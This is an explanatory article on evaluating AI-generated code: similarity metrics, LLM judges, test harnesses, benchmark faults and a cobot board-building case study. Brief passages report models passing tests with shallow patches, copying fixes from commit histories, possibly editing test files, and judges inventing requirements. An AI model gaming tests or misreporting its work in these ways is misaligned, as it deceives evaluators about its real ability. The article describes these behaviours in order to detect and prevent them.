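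Only 1.97% of the Python functions in this comparison were equivalent, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more wrong flags than correct ones. With each score's cut-off set to wrongly flag 1% of the non-equivalent functions, text scores correctly flagged 26% to 29% of the equivalent ones, and the best language-model judge flagged 68%. Among 10,000 functions, the judge would correctly flag about 134 and a text score 51 to 57, and each would wrongly flag about 98.

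### Language models as judges

A language-model judge reads the task and the program and gives a verdict or a grade. It doesn't need a reference, so it can accept a solution that nobody anticipated. Its verdicts can depend heavily on the prompt. In the results of Meeus and colleagues, the model behind the best judge found only 37% of the equivalent functions when given a different prompt.

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 26 models could pick the correct program from a pair written for a contest problem. One program in each pair had passed all its tests and the other had failed. Guessing would be right half the time. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly in 82% of pairs, while models that did not reason at length before answering stayed below 60%. Swapping the order of the two programs changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14 percentage points.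 When ten of the models graded programs one at a time from 1 to 5, they gave both programs the same grade in roughly half the pairs.

Current models judge code considerably better. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, gave six of them 1,036 short Python and Java programs and asked whether each program met its written requirements. They accepted only 1.0% of the wrong programs but rejected 10.6% of those labelled correct. The false rejection rate ranged from 1.9% for GLM 5.3 Flash to 24.8% for GPT-6 Luna.

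Many of those rejections were justified. Farrag examined 135 programs that were labelled correct but had been rejected by at least one judge when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix. At least 77 of them had real defects that the tests had missed, such as failing on very large integers. Correcting the labels lowered the false-rejection rate to 3.7% for prompts that asked only for a verdict. This figure may overstate the judges' accuracy, because the search for defects concentrated on programs they had rejected, so defects that every judge overlooked were less likely to be found.

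Asking the judges for an explanation and a fix as well as a verdict made them stricter. With that prompt, they rejected 16.0% of the programs labelled correct, or 5.9% with corrected labels. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), the study that Farrag repeated, had found a larger effect with five earlier models.

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on 114 pairs of correct and faulty Verilog modules. The best model judged 97.4% of the modules correctly. Eleven of the 12 accepted at most 3.5% of the faulty modules, but the share of correct modules rejected ranged from 2% to 59%. Some models misapplied the rules of Verilog or invented requirements that were not in the specification.

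Taking a majority vote over five answers from the same model did not help, because the five answers nearly always agreed. Putting the explanation before the verdict and telling the model to trace the logic first raised the accuracy of three weaker models by 11 to 16 percentage points. The instruction to trace the logic had no benefit when the verdict still came before the explanation.

A judge's error rates on one task may not hold for another. In *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge* (2026), GPT-4.1 mini accepted 23% of wrong programs and rejected 16% of correct ones. On Mahmud's Verilog modules, the same model accepted 2.6% of wrong ones and rejected 53.5% of correct ones. *DevBench* (2026), a benchmark for code completion, examined 50 cases in which human annotators judged its judge's grade to be wrong. The grade was too high in 31 of them, most often because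 the code looked plausible but contained a subtle logic error.

These errors distort a published score in a predictable way. If a share s of a model's programs is correct, the share that the judge accepts is

accepted = s × (1 − FR) + (1 − s) × FA

where FR is the rate of false rejections and FA the rate of false acceptances. With FR = 16% and FA = 23%, a model with 10% correct programs appears to score 29%, and a model with 60% appears to score just under 60%. The judge shrinks a gap of 50 points to about 30. A scorer who knows both error rates can reverse the calculation:

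s = (accepted − FA) / (1 − FR − FA)

To find the rates, the scorer has to run a sample of the same programs on good tests and compare the results with the judge's verdicts. The sample should include programs from every model being compared, because Jiang and colleagues found that a judge's accuracy depends partly on which model wrote the code.

### When these scores are useful

The main argument for scoring code without running it is that it takes less time and setup. On Dong and colleagues' APPS-Eval dataset, BLEU took 26 seconds, while running the full set of tests took more than six days, about 20,700 times as long. Meeus and colleagues' agent needed about two minutes for each Python function and five for each Rust function, mostly because code from real projects depends on other software that the agent had to install or imitate. Running unknown code also requires protection against programs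 that delete files or do other damage.

Some code can't be run, for example because it is half a line in an unfinished file or calls a service that the scorer can't reach. Similarity metrics and judges can still score such code, though the evidence above is a reason to treat the result as a rough estimate. If part of a dataset can be run, the scorer can use that part to check how well the similarity or judge scores predict test results. In a related approach, *DevBench* reports similarity and judge scores alongside pass@1.

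Similarity is also worth measuring for its own sake when the aim is to follow a particular style. A company may want new code to use its existing helper functions and naming conventions, and tests can't detect whether it does. Candidate C's low BLEU could be useful here because it reflects that the model wrote a loop where the reference has separate calls. The reference must then be a good example of the desired style as well as a correct program.

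## Running the code and checking the result, and how this goes wrong

Running a program shows what it does more directly than comparing its text with a reference solution, but an execution-based score also depends on the machine, the inputs and the rule for comparing results. A fault in any of these can make a correct program fail or let a wrong one pass.

### The steps of an execution-based score

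A harness takes each response from a model through seven steps.

1. Extract the code from the response, and record separately any answer that breaks off at the length limit. Zhang, Parra and colleagues (2026), in *CAUSALVERIFY*, a benchmark of statistical analyses, limited responses to 4,096 tokens. Most of the losses of Google's Gemini at this stage came from answers that had hit the limit.
2. Isolate the program in a container, a sealed-off environment with its own files and software. The container should have no network access and hold nothing that gives the answer away, such as the reference solution.
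3. Fix the software versions and the random seeds. A seed is the number from which a program generates its random numbers, so the same seed produces the same numbers every time.
4. Limit the time and memory. Without a limit, one endless loop can hold up the whole run. The time limit should be several times what the reference needs, because a busy machine runs everything more slowly.
5. Supply the inputs. Each program should start from a fresh copy of the same files, database or board, since leftovers from one program can change the result of the next.
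6. Capture the output, the exit code (a number that signals whether the program finished normally) and any state that the program leaves behind. For the board programs, that state is the contents of all 64 cells.
7. Compare the result with the expected one.

In Python, a few lines cover the time limit, the input and the captured output:

```
import subprocess, sys

def run(path, text, seconds=10):
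    try:
        p = subprocess.run([sys.executable, path], input=text,
                           capture_output=True, text=True,
                           timeout=seconds)
    except subprocess.TimeoutExpired:
        return "timeout", ""
    if p.returncode != 0:
        return "crash", p.stderr
    return "ran", p.stdout
```

This function doesn't isolate the program, so the function itself should run inside the container. It labels timeouts and crashes separately from wrong answers, which only the comparison can detect.

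Software versions can change the verdict on the same code. In the SWE-bench benchmark, a model must change the code of real Python projects to fix issues that users reported. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), some of the original tests could fail spuriously depending on the operating system or Python version. Engineers selected the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified to avoid such problems, but Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* results cover only the 484 tasks that this research group has validated on its own machines.

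The harness can also misread the test results. *UTBoost* (2025) replaced the script that reads SWE-bench's test logs and added new tests. Together, these changes exposed 345 patches (proposed code changes) that the benchmark had wrongly counted as passing.

As with exact match, the reference solutions should all pass when run through the harness in place of a model's answers. Empty answers should all fail, and a second run should give the same results.

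### Comparing the results

Requiring two outputs to be identical can be too strict, much as exact match is too strict for code. Whoever writes the scorer has to decide which differences count as errors.

| Difference | Usual rule | When the difference matters |
|---|---|---|
| Row order | ignore order but count duplicates | the task asks for sorted results |
| Column names and order | ignore | other software relies on them |
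| Extra columns | reject | the prompt doesn't make clear which columns to return |
| Small numerical differences | allow a tolerance | the answer is a count or an identification number |
| A different valid answer | check the required property | the task asks for one particular answer |

For extra columns and different answers, the right-hand column describes exceptions to the usual rule.

A database can return rows in any order unless the query contains ORDER BY. Even when the scorer ignores row order, it must count how many times each row appears, because comparing the results as sets, which count each distinct row once, doesn't show whether a query has removed duplicates. *Taming SQL Complexity* (Zeng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives the column names `TotalOrders` and `OrderCount` as an example of a harmless difference that can cause a false failure.

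Extra columns are harder to judge. Someone who asks which driver was slowest might want a name, an identification number or both. But if the scorer accepts any extra column, a query that returns every column can pass without choosing the right one. The simplest fix is to name the required columns in the prompt.

Numbers need a tolerance because computers store most fractions only approximately. In Python, `0.1 + 0.2` gives 0.30000000000000004. A common rule accepts a result x when the reference is r if

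|x − r| ≤ max(a, b × |r|)

where a is an absolute tolerance and b a relative one. The absolute tolerance matters when r is 0, since a relative tolerance then allows no difference at all.

Some tasks have several valid answers, such as two equally short routes between the same cities. The scorer can then check that the returned route exists and has the minimum length instead of comparing it with a stored route. When the answer is a formula, software can check whether it equals the reference. *LLM-Based Form Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (Chargeishvili, 2026) does this for Form, a language for the long algebraic calculations of particle physics. The harness subtracts the generated formula from the reference and has Form simplify the result. If 0 remains, the two are equal, so `b*b` passes when the reference is `b^2`.

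This method still requires each task to have one correct answer. In ten tasks from one of Chargeishvili's test sets, the model chooses its own polynomial, so there is no fixed result to subtract from. A language-model judge scored the answers to that test set against a list of requirements for each task.

### Running, passing the tests and being correct

Reports often fail to distinguish whether a program runs, passes the tests or is correct. Suppose, for example, that the only test for the five board programs checks whether the target cell holds two parts.

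| Candidate | Runs without error? | Passes the test? | Builds the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | yes | yes | yes |
| D (colours swapped) | yes | yes | no |
| E (no washer) | yes | no | no |
| Score | 5 in 5 | 4 in 5 | 3 in 5 |

Chargeishvili had seven models write programs for 44 exercises from a Form tutorial, then counted how many programs ran and how many gave the expected result. A reference program fully specified each task. Six of the models received part of a syntax guide with each exercise. The seventh, FORM-8B, was Chargeishvili's own small model, trained on Form programs.

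| Model | Ran (of 44) | Correct (of 41) | Correct as a share of those that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 24 | 8 | 33% |
| FORM-8B | 19 | 6 | 32% |
| GLM-5.2 | 14 | 9 | 64% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 11 | 6 | 55% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9 | 4 | 44% |
| Gemma 4 | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5 | 4 | 80% |

In total, 42 of the 87 programs that ran were correct (48%). The true share may be higher, because the references for three exercises print no named result, so programs for those exercises could not be checked. At most 16 of the 87 programs were for those exercises, and excluding 16 would raise the share to 59%. Chargeishvili writes that only a minority of running programs were correct "across the board", but this is true of only three of the seven models. Running is a poor guide to correctness here, since GLM-5.3 produced ten more running programs than GLM-5.2 but one fewer correct one.

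Zhang and colleagues found a smaller gap in statistical work. Their benchmark includes 100 artificial data sets. For each one, a model must write a program in R, a language for statistics, to estimate the effect of a policy or event. A reference method computes the expected estimate from the same data. The EXECUTES score records whether the program runs, and the CORRECT score records whether its estimate is within 50% of the expected one.

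Seven models made 700 attempts, which produced 426 programs that ran. Of these, 360 were correct and 66 (15.5%) were not. Forty of the 66 gave an estimate outside the permitted range, and 26 gave none that the scorer could extract. The share of running programs that were scored as incorrect rises to 27.2% if the tolerance is 10% instead of 50%, and falls only to 14.1% if it is 100%. This share was 2% for Claude Sonnet and 78% (35 of 45) for Kimi.

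These figures depend on the accuracy of the scorer, which uses an automated judge to find the estimate in a program's output. A human reviewer disagreed with the scorer's verdict in 5 of 44 sampled cases. A program must also match the benchmark's chosen statistical method, even though another method might be defensible. The gap is smaller than in the Form study, perhaps partly because R is widely used while Form appears to be almost absent from the models' training data.

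Agreement between models can't replace a reference. On one task in an early version of the benchmark, all nine models' programs ran, but models from two companies returned the same wrong estimate of 5.075 instead of 1.428.

### Weak tests

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) measured how often wrong programs passed HumanEval's tests. One task asks for the common elements of two lists in sorted order. ChatGPT's program sorted the elements and then turned them into a set, which doesn't preserve order. It passed the original tests because their short lists happened to come out in the right order.

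EvalPlus generates and runs new tests in three steps. First, ChatGPT reads the reference solution and suggests about 30 unusual inputs per task. A program then makes many small changes to these inputs, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. Finally, the harness runs the generated program and the reference on each input and compares their outputs, which is called differential testing. For 83 of the 164 tasks, its developers also wrote rules about permitted inputs, such as `n > 0`, so that programs would not fail on cases that the task excludes.

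The average number of tests per task rose from 9.6 to 764. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%. The largest relative fall across 26 models was 28.9%, in pass@100. These models are now old, but the experiment also shows which tests are worth adding. The researchers made smaller test sets by keeping the original tests and adding only the new tests that met a particular goal.

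| Goal of the added tests | Tests per task | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|
| None (original tests) | 9.6 | 88.4% |
| Run every branch of the reference that the full set runs | 11.3 | 86.0% |
| Catch errors planted in the reference | 11.4 | 82.9% |
| Catch wrong programs by other models | 13.8 | 78.7% |
| All three goals | 16.1 | 78.0% |
| Full set | 764 | 76.2% |

Sixteen well-chosen tests were almost as strict as 764. Code coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, was the least effective criterion for choosing tests, because a test can run a faulty line without revealing the fault.

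Planting errors, known as mutation testing, is also a good way to check a test set. The scorer makes faulty copies of the reference, for example by changing `<` to `<=`, and counts how many the tests reject. For `incr_list`, which adds 1 to every number in a list, a faulty copy might skip negative numbers. This copy passes the test on `[1, 2, 3]`, so the test set also needs a list with a negative number.

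Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, applied similar ideas to SWE-bench Verified. The developers who fixed each problem in that benchmark wrote the tests to check their own fix, not to tell every correct patch from every wrong one. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives the example of a curve-fitting function that should handle missing data. The test covers only the case where both the x and y values have gaps, and it accepts an incorrect patch.

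Yu and colleagues had GPT-5 write tests for each task and then add tests for relevant lines that no test had reached. GPT-5 also wrote plausible but wrong patches, then wrote tests to reject the ones that still passed. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 patches from 30 leading systems that had passed the original tests. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

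The average score fell by 10.3 percentage points with GPT-5's first set of tests, by 11.3 with the tests for unreached lines and by 14.6 with the tests against wrong patches. Tests aimed at particular errors were again more effective than tests meant to raise coverage. Scores fell by a similar average, 16.5 points, on a sample from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with harder tasks, so harder tasks do not necessarily have better tests.

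A manual inspection found that some of the new tests, for 53 of the 500 tasks, were faulty because they required details of the reference solution. The published results use corrected versions of these tests. Excluding the 53 tasks reduces the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15.2% of the total.

A patch can also fail a test without clearly being wrong. In one Django task, the model has to change how a program passes a database password to another program. The original test uses only a text password, while a new test also uses other types, such as a whole number. Twenty-five patches fail the new test because they don't convert the number to text. Yu and colleagues consider the conversion part of the task, but their summary of the task doesn't mention numeric passwords. A stricter test can therefore cause false failures, even as it prevents false passes, if the prompt leaves a requirement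 unclear.

### Overly specific tests

OpenAI found many false failures in SWE-bench Verified. It audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the 138 tasks. The tests required particular implementation details in 35.5% of the tasks and checked for behaviour missing from the description in 18.8%. Another 5.1% had other faults.

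One task is to change Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the description, so a working solution that uses another name fails before the tests start. In another task, from the mathematics library SymPy, the original developer fixed three problems at once. The tests check all three, but the description covers only one.

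The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 found hard. It corresponds to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full benchmark. OpenAI did not audit 362 of the benchmark's tasks.

Overly specific tests can also favour models that have seen the solution in their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of Django had introduced it. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

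OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review with a final human check identified 200 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks as broken, and a separate group of engineers identified 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of tasks are broken, including those with weak tests as well as those with overly specific ones. The engineers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports that a separate audit of the whole benchmark found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable because of unclear descriptions or narrow tests.

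The same fault affected another part of the Form study, which used 100 less detailed instructions. FORM-8B wrote programs that ran for 83 of them, but its programs gave the expected result for only 16 of the 89 instructions that allowed a check. Chargeishvili read the instructions and found that many did not fully determine the answer. One reference multiplied the result by a symbol that the instruction never mentioned. The low score therefore reflects both real errors and correct programs that followed another reasonable reading of the instructions.

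To find tests that enforce requirements missing from the prompt, someone who has not seen the reference solution can write a second one from the prompt alone. If a test rejects the second solution and the scorer can't point to a sentence in the prompt that it violates, either the prompt or the test needs to change. When a second solution would take too long to write, reading a sample of failed programs serves the same purpose.

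### Wrong references

A wrong reference can produce both false passes and false failures. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) audited BIRD Mini-Dev in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, which Dave and colleagues cite, and found errors in 263 of its 498 examples (52.8%). An example counted as wrong if the query did not fit the question or the data, if it relied on a mistaken fact, or if the question was ambiguous. For instance, one question asks about pupils in grades 1 to 12, but the reference uses a column that also includes kindergarten.

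To see how such errors affect scores, the researchers took 100 random examples from BIRD's larger development set, corrected the 48 that had errors, and ran 16 text-to-SQL systems on both versions. In several examples, the reference query omitted DISTINCT and so counted duplicates. A system called CHESS wrote correct queries for five of these examples and was marked wrong on all five. Another system, SFT CodeS-15B, made the same mistake as the reference on two of the five and passed both.

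On average, the corrections changed 16.4 of a system's 100 verdicts from wrong to right and 8.0 from right to wrong. CHESS's score rose from 62% to 81%, while SFT CodeS-15B's fell from 56% to 52%. Systems moved five places in the ranking on average, and up to nine.

| System | Place on the original examples | Place on the corrected examples |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 |
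| GSR | 4 | 13 |
| GenaSQL | 6 | 1 (tied) |
| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 |

GSR fell nine places even though its score rose slightly, because most of the other systems gained more. The correlation between the original and corrected rankings was only 0.32. The sample was not obviously unusual, since the original ranking on the 100 examples correlated at 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set.

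Fairer scoring accounts for only part of this movement. The researchers also rewrote 19 of the questions, so some systems may have gained because the task was clearer. Each of the 100 examples is worth one percentage point, so systems with similar scores can easily change places. The large moves are better evidence of a problem than the exact new order.

Correcting the references was not always enough, because some wrong queries gave the right result on the available data, so the researchers also changed the data for six examples. One question asks for the slowest third lap in the history of the French Grand Prix. The reference sorted the lap times as text, which puts `11:00.365` before `1:45.000` because the digit 1 comes before a colon. The database had no lap long enough to reveal the error, so the researchers added one of 11 minutes.

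HumanEval's reference solutions had errors too. Liu and colleagues wrote their own solutions to its 164 tasks, compared the outputs, and found that 18 of the reference solutions were faulty. One function for checking dates rejected 31 December 1999 because a missing pair of brackets changed the meaning of a condition.

A useful check for any benchmark is to write a second reference solution and run both on many inputs. If their outputs differ, at least one is wrong, though this check can miss mistakes they share. An AI reviewer can reduce the work. Jin and colleagues built one that tests each reference with a series of small queries and reports possible errors to human experts, who confirmed 83% of its reports on BIRD Mini-Dev.

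### Programs that fit only the tests

A model's code can also pass the tests without doing the task. The `incr_list` function that always returns `[2, 3, 4]` is an extreme case. Less obvious solutions handle the inputs that tests are likely to contain and fail on everything else.

Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the patches that had passed SWE-bench's original tests but failed the new ones. Of these, 35 were incomplete fixes that handled the main case and missed others, and 47 had logic errors. The researchers suggest that models learn to write such shallow fixes because training rewards them for passing tests. The figures fit that explanation but don't prove it. SWE-bench hides its tests from the model, so an incomplete fix may be an oversight of the kind human programmers also make.

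Copying is another way to pass without solving the task. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models had found solutions in the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes. A copied solution may be correct, so better tests won't detect the copying, but its score is no evidence that the model could have written the fix.

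Several precautions make these shortcuts harder or reveal them:

- Give the model a few example tests and keep others hidden. A program that passes the examples and fails many hidden tests may have been written to fit the examples.
- Change the numbers, names or data in the hidden tests from time to time, so that memorised answers stop working.
- Remove the reference solution and any later project history from the container.
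- Restore the original test files before scoring, in case the model has edited them.
- Read a sample of the model's actions as well as its final code. A search through old commits leaves no trace in the finished program.

### What tests leave out

A software project needs code that its developers can read and maintain, as well as code that works. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured how much this matters in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). It asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written patches for three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025; 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed.

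The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, but approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 0.68, so a rate of 34% became 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' approval rate was 24.2 percentage points lower than the test score on average. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the average gap was 34.9 points.

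The maintainers rejected patches mainly because they didn't solve the problem, broke other code, or were of poor quality, for example because they were too long or ignored the project's conventions. The first two reasons suggest false passes. Functional tests are not meant to measure quality, and poor quality accounted for a larger share of rejections for GPT-5's patches than for those by recent Claude models.

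The study doesn't show that the models couldn't write acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises the work. The maintainers also lacked the automatic checks they normally use, and the newest model in the study is now more than a year old. The adjustment assumes that the maintainers were as likely to reject a good patch from a model as one from a person.

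METR counted patches that failed the tests as unacceptable. To check this assumption, it had maintainers review the 31 failed patches, which covered 27 tasks, and they found a valid patch for only one task. This suggests fewer false failures than OpenAI's audit does, but the results are compatible. With 27 tasks, the true share of tasks with a valid failed patch could be as high as 19% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). The maintainers could also have rejected a working patch for its style, and OpenAI deliberately looked at tasks that a model had failed.

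### Formal equivalence checking

For some languages, a verifier can check all possible inputs at once instead of running the code on a sample. SQL suits this because most queries use a few well-defined operations. Zeng and colleagues call two queries semantically equivalent if they return the same result on every database with a given schema, which is a much stronger requirement than returning the same result on one test database.

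Suppose the reference query lists the sales staff who earn more than 50,000, and the generated query leaves out the salary condition. If all the sales staff in the test database earn more than that, both queries return the same rows and the wrong one passes. A verifier treats the contents of the tables as unknowns and looks for values that would make the results differ. Here, a database with a single salesperson who earns 40,000 would prove that the queries are not equivalent.

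Zeng and colleagues describe two verifiers. Cosette translates two queries into a formal language and looks for a proof that they are equivalent or a database on which they give different results. SQLSolver turns the comparison into a problem in whole-number arithmetic. No method can decide whether every pair of SQL queries is equivalent, so a scorer needs a third verdict, "unknown". If a verifier proves 60% of a model's queries equivalent to their references, finds a difference in 25% and can't decide the other 15%, the true share of equivalent queries is between 60% and 75%.

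Proving that a query is equivalent to the reference shows that the query is correct only if the reference is correct. If the reference wrongly omits DISTINCT, a verifier will correctly prove that a query with the same error is equivalent, and will reject the query that answers the question. Verification alone would therefore not make scores on BIRD Mini-Dev reliable.

Formal equivalence can also be stricter than users need. A verifier may find a difference only on a database that could never exist, such as one with negative salaries, if the schema doesn't rule it out. An ambiguous question may have two good queries that are not equivalent. Zeng and colleagues therefore define weak equivalence, which covers queries that will most likely give the same results in practice. They suggest that a business may prefer this looser standard because rejecting a useful query can do more harm than accepting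 one with a minor flaw.

Verifiers are much harder to build for general programming languages, which is one reason Liu and colleagues chose to improve HumanEval's tests instead. For SQL, the two methods work well together. The scorer can run every query first and use the verifier only on those that pass. When the verifier finds a realistic database on which a passing query returns a different result from the reference query, the scorer can add that database to the tests and use it to check every other system.

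## Board-building experiments with zero exact match and successful execution

A single run shows whether a board-building program works, so checking it doesn't require a large set of tests or a formal verifier. In the experiments by Kranti and colleagues, this check and exact match often gave opposite results for the same program.

### The task

Cobots are robots that work next to people on assembly lines, and programming one usually takes an expert. Kranti and colleagues wanted to know whether a language model could turn a worker's plain instructions into code that a cobot could reuse. They simulated placing parts on the eight-by-eight grid from the earlier example, without a physical robot. In the first version of the paper, from September 2024, they called the task RATS. In the version they presented at a robotics workshop in 2025, they called it SARTCo, short for "Spatial Arrangement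 and Reconstruction Tasks for Cobots", and reported the same scores.

The parts are washers, nuts, screws and bridges, each in red, green, blue or yellow. A bridge covers two neighbouring cells in the same row or column. The simulator bans stacking similar parts and placing anything on a screw. It also allows a bridge only across two cells with equally high stacks, and only below the third level. A program that breaks a rule or places a part outside the grid stops with an error.

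An object is a connected group of parts. A simple board holds one object, while a regular board repeats the same object in a pattern, such as a diagonal or the four corners. The paper divides regular boards by whether the object is simple, with a base that fits in one cell, or complex, with a base that covers several. If the object is complex, the program has to leave enough room between the copies. The researchers could generate about 355,000 different boards from 33 program templates. They drew 130 test boards at random for each of three categories: simple boards, regular boards of simple objects and regular boards of complex objects.

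The instructions also came in three kinds. Template instructions either list every part with its colour, row and column or describe the pattern in fixed phrases. A student assistant spent about 20 hours writing a second set in free language. The three language models in the study wrote the third set from a text description of each target board.

For a simple board, the reference solution can take three forms. For the red nut and yellow washer of the earlier example, they would look roughly like this:

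```
# 1. Put commands
put(board, 'nut', 'red', 4, 2)
put(board, 'washer', 'yellow', 4, 2)

# 2. A function made of put commands
def nw(board, colors, x, y):
    put(board, 'nut', 'red', 4, 2)
    put(board, 'washer', 'yellow', 4, 2)
nw(board, ['red', 'yellow'], 4, 2)

# 3. A function with a loop
def nw(board, colors, x, y):
    for part, color in zip(['nut', 'washer'], colors):
        put(board, part, color, x, y)
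nw(board, ['red', 'yellow'], 4, 2)
```

Only the last form is reusable. The function in the second form ignores the colours and position it receives and always builds the same thing in the same place. For regular boards, the model writes loops that call an object's function at each position in the pattern.

### Models and scores

The researchers tested CodeLlama-34B (August 2023), a preview version of GPT-4 (November 2023) and Claude 3 Opus (March 2024). All three are far behind current models, so their scores are useful mainly for comparing the scoring methods. Each prompt explained the grid and the `put` function and gave five worked examples in the required form. The examples did not share the test board's combination of parts or its location. The temperature was 0, and answers were limited to 250 tokens.

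Each program received three scores: exact match (EM), CodeBLEU and execution success (ES). For ES, the simulator runs the program and compares the type, colour and location of every part on the finished board with the target. The appendix containing the earlier example gives all three scores for its five programs, which are meant to build the nut and washer with a loop function.

| Program | Exact match | CodeBLEU | Rebuilds the board? |
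|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to the reference | yes | 1.00 | yes |
| No spaces between the arguments of `put` | no | 0.86 | yes |
| A different kind of loop | no | 0.70 | yes |
| Colours swapped | no | 0.93 | no |
| A screw in place of the washer | no | 0.95 | no |

Both wrong programs score higher on CodeBLEU than the two correct programs that differ from the reference. Kranti and colleagues conclude that only execution success is reliable for this task.

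### The results

The table gives EM for all three models together and ES for each model.

| Task | Instructions | EM | ES, CodeLlama | ES, GPT-4 | ES, Claude 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put commands | template | 0.97–1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Function made of put commands | template | 0 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Function with a loop | template | 0 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| Function with a loop | human | 0 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
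| Function with a loop | model | 0 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Regular board, simple objects | template | 0 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Regular board, simple objects | human | 0 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Regular board, simple objects | model | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Regular board, complex objects | template | 0 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Regular board, complex objects | human | 0 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.04 |

The two scores agree on plain put commands. When the task calls for a function or a loop, EM is 0 for every model under every kind of instruction, while ES ranges from 0 to 1.00. GPT-4 has an EM of 0 and an ES of 1.00 in two of these rows, functions made of put commands and regular boards of simple objects. In each case, its code rebuilt all 130 boards but never matched the reference code exactly.

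The rows with an EM of 0 cover 27 combinations of model, task and instructions, or 3,510 programs. According to the paper's error counts, about 1,400 of these programs rebuilt their board exactly. EM therefore gives a model that solved every task the same score as one that solved none.

### Why exact match was zero

The difference is probably due to how many ways each task allows a correct program to be written. For a put command, the instruction fixes the part, colour, row and column, and the examples in the prompt fix everything else, so a correct answer can hardly differ from the reference. Tasks with loops allow more variation. To place an object in the first and fifth rows, a program can loop over `[0, 4]` or `range(0, 8, 4)`, or call the function separately for each row. A few such choices can bring exact match close to 0.

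However, freedom of wording doesn't explain the scores for functions made of put commands. GPT-4 and CodeLlama both averaged a CodeBLEU of 1.00 there, and an average has to be at least 0.995 to round to 1.00. If missing spaces lower a program's score by 0.14, as in the appendix, at most four of the 130 programs could have had even that small a difference. Yet none of the 130 matched its reference exactly, so the programs must have differed from their references in some way that hardly affects CodeBLEU.

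Differences in line breaks, blank lines and indentation are plausible causes of the zero exact match. The CodeBLEU software that the researchers used splits code at white space by default, according to its page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. The parts of the score that compare words are therefore the same whether a space or a new line separates two words. A missing space does lower the score, because `shape,color` becomes one word instead of two. One extra blank line in every output, or in every reference, would produce an EM of 0 and a CodeBLEU of 1.00.

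The paper's two descriptions of EM also suggest that formatting contributed to the zero scores. The main text describes a comparison "at the token level", which would normally ignore spaces between function arguments. The appendix requires strict equality with the reference string and counts any difference in formatting as a failure. Its example with missing spaces fails, although a token comparison would accept it. Anyone who reads only the main text would therefore expect more lenient scoring than the results use.

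This argument relies on the published CodeBLEU scores, and at least one of them is doubtful. For loop functions with human-written instructions, GPT-4 again averages 1.00, although 108 of its 130 programs failed. A failed program must differ from the reference somewhere, and in the appendix one wrong part or a swap of colours lowers the score by at least 0.05. At that rate, 108 failures would bring the average down to about 0.96. Perhaps the scorer compared only part of each program, or the figure is a mistake.

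Differences in wording and formatting may both have contributed to the zero exact match on the loop tasks. CodeBLEU on template instructions was between 0.95 and 0.99 for functions with a loop and regular boards of simple objects, which leaves room for real differences in wording. But if wording were the only cause, a few of the 1,400 correct programs would probably have matched by chance, since each prompt included five examples of the required style. No matches at all is more typical of one difference that affects every program. Repeating the comparison with standardised white space would show how much of the zero is due to formatting.

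### Whether the programs were equivalent

Kranti and colleagues write that the exact-match score of zero indicates code that is "not semantically identical to the ground truth" and may have formatting discrepancies. Their results contradict the first claim. GPT-4's programs with functions made of put commands built the same board as the reference in all 130 cases, so they were functionally equivalent to it. The score shows only that the texts differed. Elsewhere, the paper attributes the zeros to strict matching criteria, which is the better explanation.

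The study aimed to produce reusable code, but ES tests the functions in these programs only with the position and colours in the instruction. A function with a fixed position therefore passes, as does one that works anywhere on the grid. To check whether a function is reusable, the scorer would have to call it again with other colours and at another position. The reference in the second form would fail this check because it ignores both the colours and the position.

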